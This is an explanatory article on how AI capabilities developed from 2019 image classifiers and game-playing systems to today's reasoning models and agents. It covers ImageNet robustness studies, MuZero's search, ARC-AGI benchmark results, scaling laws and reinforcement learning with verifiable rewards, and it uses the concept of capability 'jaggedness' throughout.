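# From image classification in 2019 to strategic planning today: how AI capabilities grew and why they remain uneven

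## What do image classification, strategic planning and "spikiness" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs for tasks people do by perceiving, reasoning or using language. Around 2019, researchers still measured much of its progress by image classification, in which a program takes a photograph and returns one label for it from a fixed list. As of late 2026, companies also use AI for strategic planning, which means choosing a course of action toward a distant goal under uncertainty, often while other people react, and changing the plan as events unfold. AI's abilities have grown unevenly. A system may solve mathematics problems that most graduates cannot, yet fail at something a child can do. Researchers call this unevenness spikiness or jaggedness.

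### Networks, classifiers and benchmarks

Nearly all of these systems are neural networks, which are programs that turn one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. The usual first exercise is reading handwritten digits. An image 28 pixels high and 28 wide has 784 pixels, and each pixel becomes a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), as Brown University's teaching pages explain. These numbers enter the bottom layer. Every unit in the next layer multiplies each number it receives by a "weight", adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after a small change such as turning negative sums into zero. The top layer has ten units, one per digit, and the unit with the largest output gives the answer.

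At the start the weights are random, and so are the answers. Training corrects the weights by example. The standard set of digits, MNIST, which NumPy's tutorial uses, has 60,000 training images with their correct labels. A training program runs an image through the network, measures the error E in the ten outputs, and works out how much E would change if a given weight w changed slightly. Then it nudges the weight in the direction that shrinks the error:

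w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose the network gives an image of a 7 a score of 0.2 for "7" and 0.6 for "1". After one step, the scores might be 0.21 and 0.59. After many thousands of steps, even a simple network classifies about 98% of new digits correctly, although nobody wrote a rule for what a 7 looks like.

The digit reader is an image classifier. A classifier for photographs takes in more pixels and has a longer list of labels. *Jagged Intelligence*, a 2026 Yale Review essay by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a network that takes a photo of a dog and outputs the breed. Such a network can output only the breed, not where the dog is running or whether to get out of its way.

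MNIST also has 10,000 test images that the network never meets in training. Together with a scoring rule (count the share of correct labels) they make a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which people compare AI systems. A benchmark saturates when the best systems score so high that it no longer tells them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a calculation. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ on a test with n questions, and divide the gap by the uncertainty one would expect in it:

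R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

They use √n where a textbook would have n, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate the comparison. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. For example, on a test of 10,000 images, invented top scores of 99.8% and 99.6% give R ≈ 0.26 and an index of about 0.94, which they class as very high. Invented scores of 70% and 50% on the same test give R ≈ 2.9 and an index close to zero.

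The index alone does not distinguish a solved test from one on which every model is stuck at the same low score, so Akhtar and colleagues also require scores to lie near the benchmark's apparent ceiling. When models score alike but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnation. Their definition of saturation leaves out human performance, since models can pass the human level and still differ from one another. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 were saturated, and older ones were saturated more often. If a test was sound, saturation means that the task it measures, but not necessarily any other, is more or less solved.

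### Language models, rewards and agents

A language model is, in a sense, also a classifier. Its input is a stretch of text, its labels are the words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and its output is the probability that each one comes next. The Yale Review essay uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". A trained model should assign a high probability to "deserved" or "expected" and a very low one to "grapes". Training adjusts the weights as it does for digits, but nobody has to label the data, because the right answer is the word that comes next in the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion weights.

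To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this step lets a language model produce a recipe, a proof or a marketing plan, though the plan may not be good. An image classifier can return only labels from a preset list. Predicting text does not by itself make a model useful, so companies train it further on conversations and on people's choices between alternative replies.

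They also use reinforcement learning, in which the learner tries things and receives rewards or penalties instead of copying correct answers. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) imagined a kitchen robot that could chop beef with either hand and had a number for how desirable each option was. Whenever the robot banged its elbow, a "pain" program lowered the number for the option it had just used. When a task went efficiently, a "pleasure" program raised it. After enough collisions, the robot would chop with the other hand.

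With language models, the reward often comes from an automatic check. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more probable. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, describes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) how it became a major stage of training that year. He notes that models trained this way began to break problems into intermediate steps and go back and forth over them, strategies that human trainers could hardly have written out in advance because nobody knew which ones would suit the model. The method needs a check, which is available for a sum but not for a five-year business plan, at least until the five years have passed.

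An agent is a model in a loop with the outside world. The model outputs an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. A coding agent asked to repair a program may run the tests, get an error message, change a line, run the tests again, and stop when they pass. Karpathy calls Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, the first convincing example of an agent, and describes an agent as something that strings together tool use and reasoning "in a loopy way".

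### Planning: a puzzle, an opponent, a shop

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions expected to reach a goal. The word covers activities so different that success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

Suppose three blocks are on a table, with C on top of A and B standing alone. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, and only one block may move at a time. Putting A on B first fails because B can't then move onto C with A on top of it. Putting B on C first fails because A is then trapped under both. The solution is to put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Such puzzles can become very long and hard, but the rules are complete, nothing moves unless the solver moves it, and a simple program can check any proposed solution. Programs have solved simulated block-stacking puzzles since the 1970s.

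Chess has complete rules too, but the opponent makes half the moves, so a fixed list of moves is useless as a plan. The player needs an answer to each reply the opponent might make, and good opponents choose the reply that is worst for the player. In poker or a negotiation, the other side also has information that the planner lacks. At least in games, it is still easy to check who won.

*Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk the policy researcher Helen Toner gave in October 2025, describes an Anthropic experiment in which the company's model Claude ran a small store for the staff. Claude had to decide what to sell, set prices and discuss with customers what they wanted. No rulebook lists the possible moves in such a situation. The goal is open to interpretation, important facts may be missing, and the results arrive late and depend partly on luck. Toner gives business strategy as an example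 of work for which there is not yet a good way to tell what will succeed years later.

Strategic planning mainly means competing against an opponent or pursuing a distant goal in an open-ended situation. Real cases often combine the two. A shop, for example, pursues long-term goals while facing competitors. The block puzzle doesn't count as strategic planning, however many moves it takes, because it has no unknowns and doesn't react to what the planner does.

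The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complains in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that many researchers generalize from AI's success at chess to running a company or even a government. As evidence, he cites fifty years of reasoning programs that worked in closed domains with fully specified rules but failed outside them. Most of those programs were not language models, so their failures don't settle what today's systems can do in open situations. But they are a good reason to test today's systems in those situations rather than infer the answer from chess.

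### Spikiness, or jaggedness

A capability profile is a system's levels of performance on many kinds of task, viewed side by side. Spikiness is the unevenness of that profile compared with the human one, with some skills far above what people can do and others far below. Jaggedness means the same thing. Karpathy's review uses both words in a single sentence, and *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines jaggedness in terms of "ability spikes".

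People noticed this unevenness long before they called it "spikiness". In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Three years later, Moravec gave examples. Programs for pure reasoning performed about as well as college freshmen, but when laboratories in the early 1970s connected computers to cameras and robot arms, the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Carnegie Mellon University had built two computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but robotics could not yet produce a machine that reliably found and moved the pieces.

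His explanation was evolutionary. Seeing and moving have had hundreds of millions of years to improve, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps a hundred thousand years old, and "in an absolute sense, we're not very good at it". We don't notice how hard seeing is because everyone can do it. The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* illustrates this with a row of handwritten digits. Most people read them without effort, but the primary visual cortex, which handles only the first stage of the work, has 140 million neurons in each hemisphere.

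Narayanan objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, but AI researchers mostly discuss the ones that fit. They have little interest in tasks like tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both people and machines, or predicting stock prices, which is hard for both. With such cases left out, the remaining tasks seem to show that machines find easy what people find hard, and the reverse. He adds that computer vision was a favorite example of the paradox until about 2012, when neural networks suddenly became good at recognizing objects.

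This criticism seems right about the paradox as a law, but it doesn't rule out a weaker version. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, says only that difficulty for humans correlates weakly, at best, with difficulty for machines. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but took until the 2010s to match people at marking out each cat in a photograph. Spikiness requires only that human difficulty be a poor guide to machine difficulty, not that machines be bad at whatever people find easy.

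The current vocabulary dates from 2023, when the working paper *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* described the limit of AI's abilities as a jagged line. The paper, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, reports an experiment with management consultants. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of the line, and nothing about the tasks shows which one AI can do.

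Karpathy came up with the term "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, in a social media post titled *Jagged Intelligence* that collected mistakes by the leading models of the time. Models gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, made senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Systems that could name thousands of kinds of dogs and flowers could not tell whether two circles overlapped. These are failures of 2024 models and don't show what models get wrong now. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper. Karpathy answered that he might have come across it.

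In that post, Karpathy contrasted the models with people, whose abilities, he wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. By the end of 2025, he approved of a drawing that showed human intelligence as jagged too, in its own way. The two views are compatible. Children get better at most things at once, but as adults they can still recognize a face instantly and be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads. Morris and colleagues account for this unevenness by defining jaggedness relative to people. A model with the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as a human population counts as smooth, and a model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern differs from the human one. Without a human comparison, it would be hard to say what being "equally good" at chess and at recognizing faces means.

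Jaggedness can be judged against two human standards. Dell'Acqua and colleagues start from how hard a task seems to people, while Morris and colleagues start from how well people actually do it. These standards can disagree. For example, a probability riddle may look trivial even though most people get it wrong. A model that fails it looks jagged by the first standard but not by the second.

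## What could AI do in 2019, and where did it already fail?

In 2019, one AI system could label photographs better than most people, two others beat professionals at complicated video games, and a fourth could continue a paragraph in fluent English, but none could do another's task. Studies from the same period found that image classifiers, the most mature of these systems, failed on photographs that people find easy.

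### ImageNet

Vision researchers competed mainly on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in 1,000 categories. The standard version has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 for testing. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five highest-scoring. The looser measure makes sense because a photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp but has only one official label, and because the categories include more than a hundred dog breeds, some of which look alike.

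AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This is the sudden improvement in computer vision that Narayanan dates to 2012. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy was about 57%, and ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, reached 76%. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Hovy and colleagues, November 2019) reported 87.4% top-1 and 98.2% top-5 accuracy.

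The method gets extra training data from unlabeled photographs. A "teacher" network first learns from ImageNet's labeled images, then labels 300 million others. A larger "student" network trains on both sets while the program distorts the images and randomly switches off parts of the network. The student has to reproduce the teacher's label despite this interference, so it learns to ignore changes that shouldn't matter. Then the student becomes the teacher, and the process repeats.

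A few years earlier, Karpathy, then a doctoral student, had labeled 1,500 ImageNet pictures himself and had a top-5 error of 5.1%. By that standard, the 2019 classifiers were well past human level. But much of the difficulty for a person lies in telling apart similar breeds of dog, and the test photographs came from the same source as the training photographs. A high score showed that a classifier could sort more pictures of the same kind, but it was weaker evidence that the classifier could recognize a chair in any setting.

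### Where the classifiers failed

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether ImageNet scores would hold up on a new test built the same way. They collected 10,000 new images from a similar period on Flickr, the photo site the original images came from, and gave paid workers the original labeling instructions. Accuracy fell for every classifier they tested, from 82.9% to 72.2% for the best one and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet.

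An obvious suspicion was that researchers had spent years tuning their classifiers to the old test images. To check this, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

L_S and L_S′ are a classifier's error rates on the old and new tests. L_D and L_D′ are the error rates it would have on an unlimited supply of images gathered the old way and the new way. In words, the change is made up of tuning, a difference in difficulty, and luck in which images were drawn. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for only about one percentage point. If tuning were to blame, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, since their designers had had the longest to adapt to the old test. In fact they lost slightly less:

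new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, so the progress was real. The remaining explanation for the lower scores is that the new images were unintentionally a little harder, which was enough to cancel about five years of accuracy gains.

Engstrom and colleagues disputed the size of the effect in 2020. The builders of the new test had chosen images partly by how many workers agreed that a picture matched its label. These votes are noisy, so some images were included by luck and were harder than their votes suggested. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues found an unexplained drop of 3.6 points instead of 11.7. If they are right, the study mostly shows how hard it is to copy a benchmark.

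ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues released in late 2019, deliberately varied how objects were photographed. They paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them how to turn each object, where to put it and where to hold the camera, so some pictures show chairs lying on their backs. On the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, leading classifiers scored about 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, according to the summary in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) raises the fair objection that ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while many ObjectNet photographs show several, so a classifier that names the table under the teapot is marked wrong. Isolating the object recovered some of the lost accuracy, but a large gap remained.

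*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a harder test of ordinary, unedited photographs that classifiers mislabel. It excludes every image that ResNet-50 labeled correctly or got wrong with low confidence, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) explains. It contains 7,500 images in 200 categories. Models closely related to ResNet-50 naturally do badly on images chosen this way, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. But a much bigger network trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures still scored only 16.6%.

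Four months later, Noisy Student scored 74.2% on the same test. Xie and colleagues present this as the method's largest gain, but their results show that the same network scored 49.6% without the teacher-student training. More than half of the improvement over the Instagram model therefore did not come from the method. Noisy Student correctly labeled a picture of a dragonfly that the plain network had labeled a bullfrog, perhaps because of a dark lotus leaf on the water.

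A mistake like that suggests that the classifier relies on surfaces and surroundings. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea directly in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to people and four ImageNet classifiers. Each person saw an image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

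The cause seems to lie in the benchmark more than in the networks. A network learns whatever cues are enough to get the label right, which may not be the ones a person would use, and ImageNet does not require shape. A network that could only examine patches 9 pixels wide still reached 70% top-5 accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole training set in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue. The same ResNet-50 design, trained on the repainted images, chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

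Later models have closed most of these gaps. OpenAI's 2021 model CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned web images, matched an older ResNet's 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet. But CLIP scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A and 72.3% on ObjectNet, compared with the ResNet's 2.7% and 32.6%. In 2022, Google's CoCa reached 90.2% on ImageNet-A, 82.7% on ObjectNet, and 80.7% on the test by Recht and colleagues. In 2023, a very large Google vision network classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time, still below the human figure.

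### Planning inside a game

AI could also plan in 2019, at least in games. Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the other is doing. AlphaStar first learned to imitate recorded human games. It then played against a league of copies of itself, some of which trained specifically to find its weaknesses. By October 2019, it ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

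In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games of Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. The system had practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years. After the match, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

These games meet much of the definition of strategic planning, since they have an opponent, hidden information and a goal that may be an hour away. But each system was a network that took in the current situation, with some memory of what had come before, and output the next action, without working out a plan the way a chess player does. Any strategy it had was in its weights. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz exploited this in a January 2019 match against an early AlphaStar. He kept flying a few units to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time its entire army turned back, whereas a person would probably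 have started leaving a few defenders behind.

MuZero, which DeepMind presented in November 2019, did look ahead. It learned Go, chess, the Japanese board game shogi and 57 Atari video games. Earlier programs of this kind needed the rules in order to work out where a move would lead. MuZero learned to predict that for itself, using three functions:

- A representation function turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called a state.
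- A dynamics function takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and any points gained.
- A prediction function takes a state and outputs a probability P(a) for each action a, roughly how promising it looks at first glance, and a value for how well the game should go from there.

Before every move, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures, one branch at a time:

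1. Starting from the current state, the program chooses the action with the highest score, where score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)). Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. N(a) is how many times the search has tried that action, N is the total for all actions, and c is about 1.25.
2. It moves to the predicted next state and chooses again in the same way, until it comes to an action it has not tried from that state. In a two-player game, it scores the opponent's moves from the opponent's side.
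3. The dynamics function predicts where the untried action leads, and the prediction function gives the new state a value.
4. The program passes this value back up the branch, updating each average and count on the way.

Suppose the search has tried move A three times, with an average value of 0.40, and move B once, with a value of 0.55. The first-glance probabilities are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. With N = 4, A scores 0.40 + 1.25 × 0.6 × 2 / 4 = 0.775, and B scores 0.55 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 2 / 2 = 0.925, so the search explores B. If the new branch has a value of 0.35, B's average falls to 0.45. A now scores about 0.82 and B about 0.73, so the search goes back to A. The formula favors moves with high average values, but it also raises the scores of moves that have been tried less often. After 800 such rounds in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero plays the move it has explored most.

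The search also improves the network. After a game, training pushes P(a) toward the share of the search that each move received, and the predicted values toward the game's result. Better predictions improve the next search, which produces better training examples.

DeepMind's learning method was general, but it trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. The chess network can output only chess moves, and its dynamics function has learned only what follows from them. Even within Dota 2, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the more than 100 characters. OpenAI tried to add eight more, but the system did not learn them fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match.

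All three systems also relied on a huge number of practice games, each with a clear score at the end. An AI can't get 45,000 years of practice at setting prices in a shop like the one Anthropic gave Claude to run.

### GPT-2

GPT-2, the language model OpenAI announced in February 2019, was mediocre at nearly everything by today's standards, but it was not limited to one task. It had 1.5 billion weights and had trained on the text of eight million web pages. Its best-known sample continues a made-up news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 invented a scientist, gave him quotations and kept the story going for several paragraphs, though it also wrote that the unicorns had four horns. OpenAI's researchers had picked this sample from ten attempts. They also listed the model's typical faults, such as repeating itself, changing the subject abruptly and describing fires burning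 under water.

GPT-2 would produce a summary if "TL;DR:" followed an article, although nobody had trained it to summarize. The summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article. GPT-2 answered about 4% of questions correctly on a test of factual knowledge, and it translated English into French slightly worse than a program that swaps each word for its dictionary equivalent. METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, later estimated that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take a person about two seconds. Still, one network attempted all of these tasks without retraining, which AlphaStar and MuZero could not do.

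### A test of adapting to new problems

In his November 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that a high score on any fixed task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can achieve one with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. He proposed that the field should instead measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

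His test was a set of puzzles called ARC, now ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows pairs of colored grids, "before" and "after", that follow an unstated rule. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new "before" grid. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), puzzles usually have two to six example pairs, and the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colors. A rule might move colored cells to the bottom of the grid, or remove everything except the largest shape. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so practice on old ones should help little. Chollet also tried to limit the knowledge required to what young children have, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

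People can often spot the rule quickly, as Cognizant's researchers note, but the best program in a 2020 contest solved only about 20% of the puzzles, and GPT-3, over a hundred times larger than GPT-2, solved none. The puzzles remained easy for people and hard for AI for about five years. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%.

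Chollet's organization, the ARC Prize Foundation, has since made two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but often combines several rules in one puzzle. The best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by December 2025 scored 37.6%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

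ARC-AGI-3 also penalizes wasted moves. The score for each level is (human actions / AI actions)², capped at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25%. The human baseline is demanding because it comes from the second-best of ten first-time players.

At launch, every leading model scored below 1%. In May, GPT-5.5 was still at 0.43%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models often understood the immediate effect of an action but had a false picture of the game as a whole. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September. The newest scores, from ARC Prize's *Results* and, for the last column, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, are:

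| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last two columns differ only in the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. This seems fair, since people also remember what they were thinking a move ago. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

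These scores may not measure what Chollet wanted. Cognizant's researchers trained a network with 75 million weights, a twentieth of GPT-2's size, only on ARC puzzles. After about four hours on a single processor, it solved 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles but scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. So developers can produce skill at ARC-AGI-1 too by training on the task itself, as Chollet had warned.

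Something similar may have helped the large models on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Opus 5 was developed after the format became public and improved far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. When one of those games combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This July result does not establish how the stronger models of November would do.

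ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules, predictable consequences and definite goals. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

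## What technical changes made general planning possible?

Today's agents combine GPT-2's breadth with an ability to plan that only single-game systems had in 2019. Developers achieved this by training language models on far more text, then teaching them to follow instructions, reason in writing and check their work. They also connected the models to tools and gave them ways to keep track of what they had done.

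### More text and larger models

The basic training task is still predicting the next token (a word or word fragment), as it was for GPT-2, but models now train on far more text. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes training the largest on 15 trillion and most of the others on 22 trillion. The text includes web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific papers.

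Much of this text shows people working toward goals, as in recipes, proofs and records of programmers debugging code. To predict the next line of a recipe well, a model needs some grasp of which steps come first. Models therefore learned ways to break goals into steps in nearly every subject people write about, but they did not learn to do so reliably.

Companies could justify the expense partly because the results were predictable. Training lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that with enough text the loss falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows:

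L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of weights multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for computation is 0.050, so ten times as much computation lowers the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over more than six orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could train small models to forecast how a large one would perform.

Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any extra computation on size. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and disagreed. They fitted a formula that also includes D, the number of training tokens:

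L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the third is the penalty for too little text. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model gets less text. The best compromise is where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost:

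αA / N^α = βB / D^β

In practice α and β are nearly equal, so the best ratio of tokens to weights is almost constant, at (B/A)^(1/α). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) calculates this ratio as 20 tokens per weight, using α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computation as training Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The K2-Horizon model with 7 billion weights was trained on about 3,000 tokens per weight, presumably because a small model is cheaper to run once it is trained.

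These laws forecast the average error in predicting text. They do not directly forecast whether a model can carry out a plan.

### From examples to instructions

GPT-3 could take up a new task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without any change to its weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's researchers typically gave it 10 to 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one. If a prompt lists several goals, each followed by numbered steps, and ends with "Goal: repot a plant. Steps:", the most likely continuation is a list of steps for repotting a plant. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this as a form of pattern completion. Larger models gained more from the examples, but the gain could be small. On a test of conversational questions, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several.

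This meant a user could set up a new kind of planning problem in a page of text instead of training a new network for it.

Instruction tuning made the examples mostly unnecessary. A model that has only learned to continue web text may answer a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore train it further on instructions paired with good responses. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and a second network learns to predict their preferences. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training then adjusts the language model to produce replies that this second network scores highly. A user can now state a goal and its constraints in a sentence and get a plan that addresses them. But the training rewards plans that look good to a reader, whether or not they would work.

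### Reasoning in writing

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. If someone asks for only the answer to 17 × 24 + 38 × 11, the model has to begin the answer without writing down either product. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", that result becomes part of its input for the next step. In 2022, researchers got models to work this way by putting worked solutions in the prompt. Others found that adding "Let's think step by step" also helped.

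*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how much written reasoning matters. Models received a table that assigned numbers to five-letter words, then had to add up the numbers for a given list of words. This required no planning, because the list specified every step. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

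A model that writes out its reasoning can split a goal into parts, store intermediate results and look ahead ("if I sell the car first, I can't drive to the interview"). But prompting alone does not train it to notice when its reasoning has gone wrong.

### Learning to check and backtrack

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was trained to do that. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high school students, it averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the company's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each problem. OpenAI did not publish the details of its method. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which includes this problem:

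If a > 1, what is the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x?

Training on such a problem works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
2. Squaring both sides twice gives x⁴ − 2ax² − x + a² − a = 0. This equation has four real solutions, which add up to zero, so a careless attempt answers 0. But squaring can introduce false solutions. For a = 3 the four are 1, −2, and roughly 2.30 and −1.30, and only x = 1 satisfies the original equation. An attempt that checks finds the single real solution, (√(4a − 3) − 1) / 2.
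3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. (A smaller matter, which the calculation below leaves out, is a reward for using the required format.)
4. The program compares each attempt with its group: A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r). If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
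5. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these scores. A limit keeps any one update from changing the model too much.

DeepSeek published part of one of the model's attempts at this problem. The model squares both sides twice, reaches the equation in step 2, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek did not reward the model for writing "wait", but if attempts in which the model rechecks its work succeed more often, training makes rechecking more common. Over 10,400 rounds of training, the model's responses grew longer and its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human examples of how to reason.

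When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from it because there is no difference to compare. The K2-Horizon team therefore removed reasoning problems that its model already solved more than 80% of the time. The method also gives every token in an attempt the same score, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive step. It only works when a program can check the answers, which is one reason models improved unevenly.

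The Alignment Forum post *o1 a technical primer* calls the result "implicit search". A reasoning model writes out one approach, may abandon it and then writes another. The text is the only record of the search, whereas MuZero uses separate software to keep track of the branches.

### Acting and seeing the result

An agent extends this reasoning into the outside world. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write the loop this way. At step t, the model's input is the history

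h_t = (x, o₁, a₁, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

where x is the task, each a is an action and each o is an observation, such as a web page or an error message. The model chooses the action a_t, the environment returns o_{t+1}, and both join the history. Where MuZero had to predict, an agent can often just try something and read the result, so its plan doesn't have to be complete before it starts.

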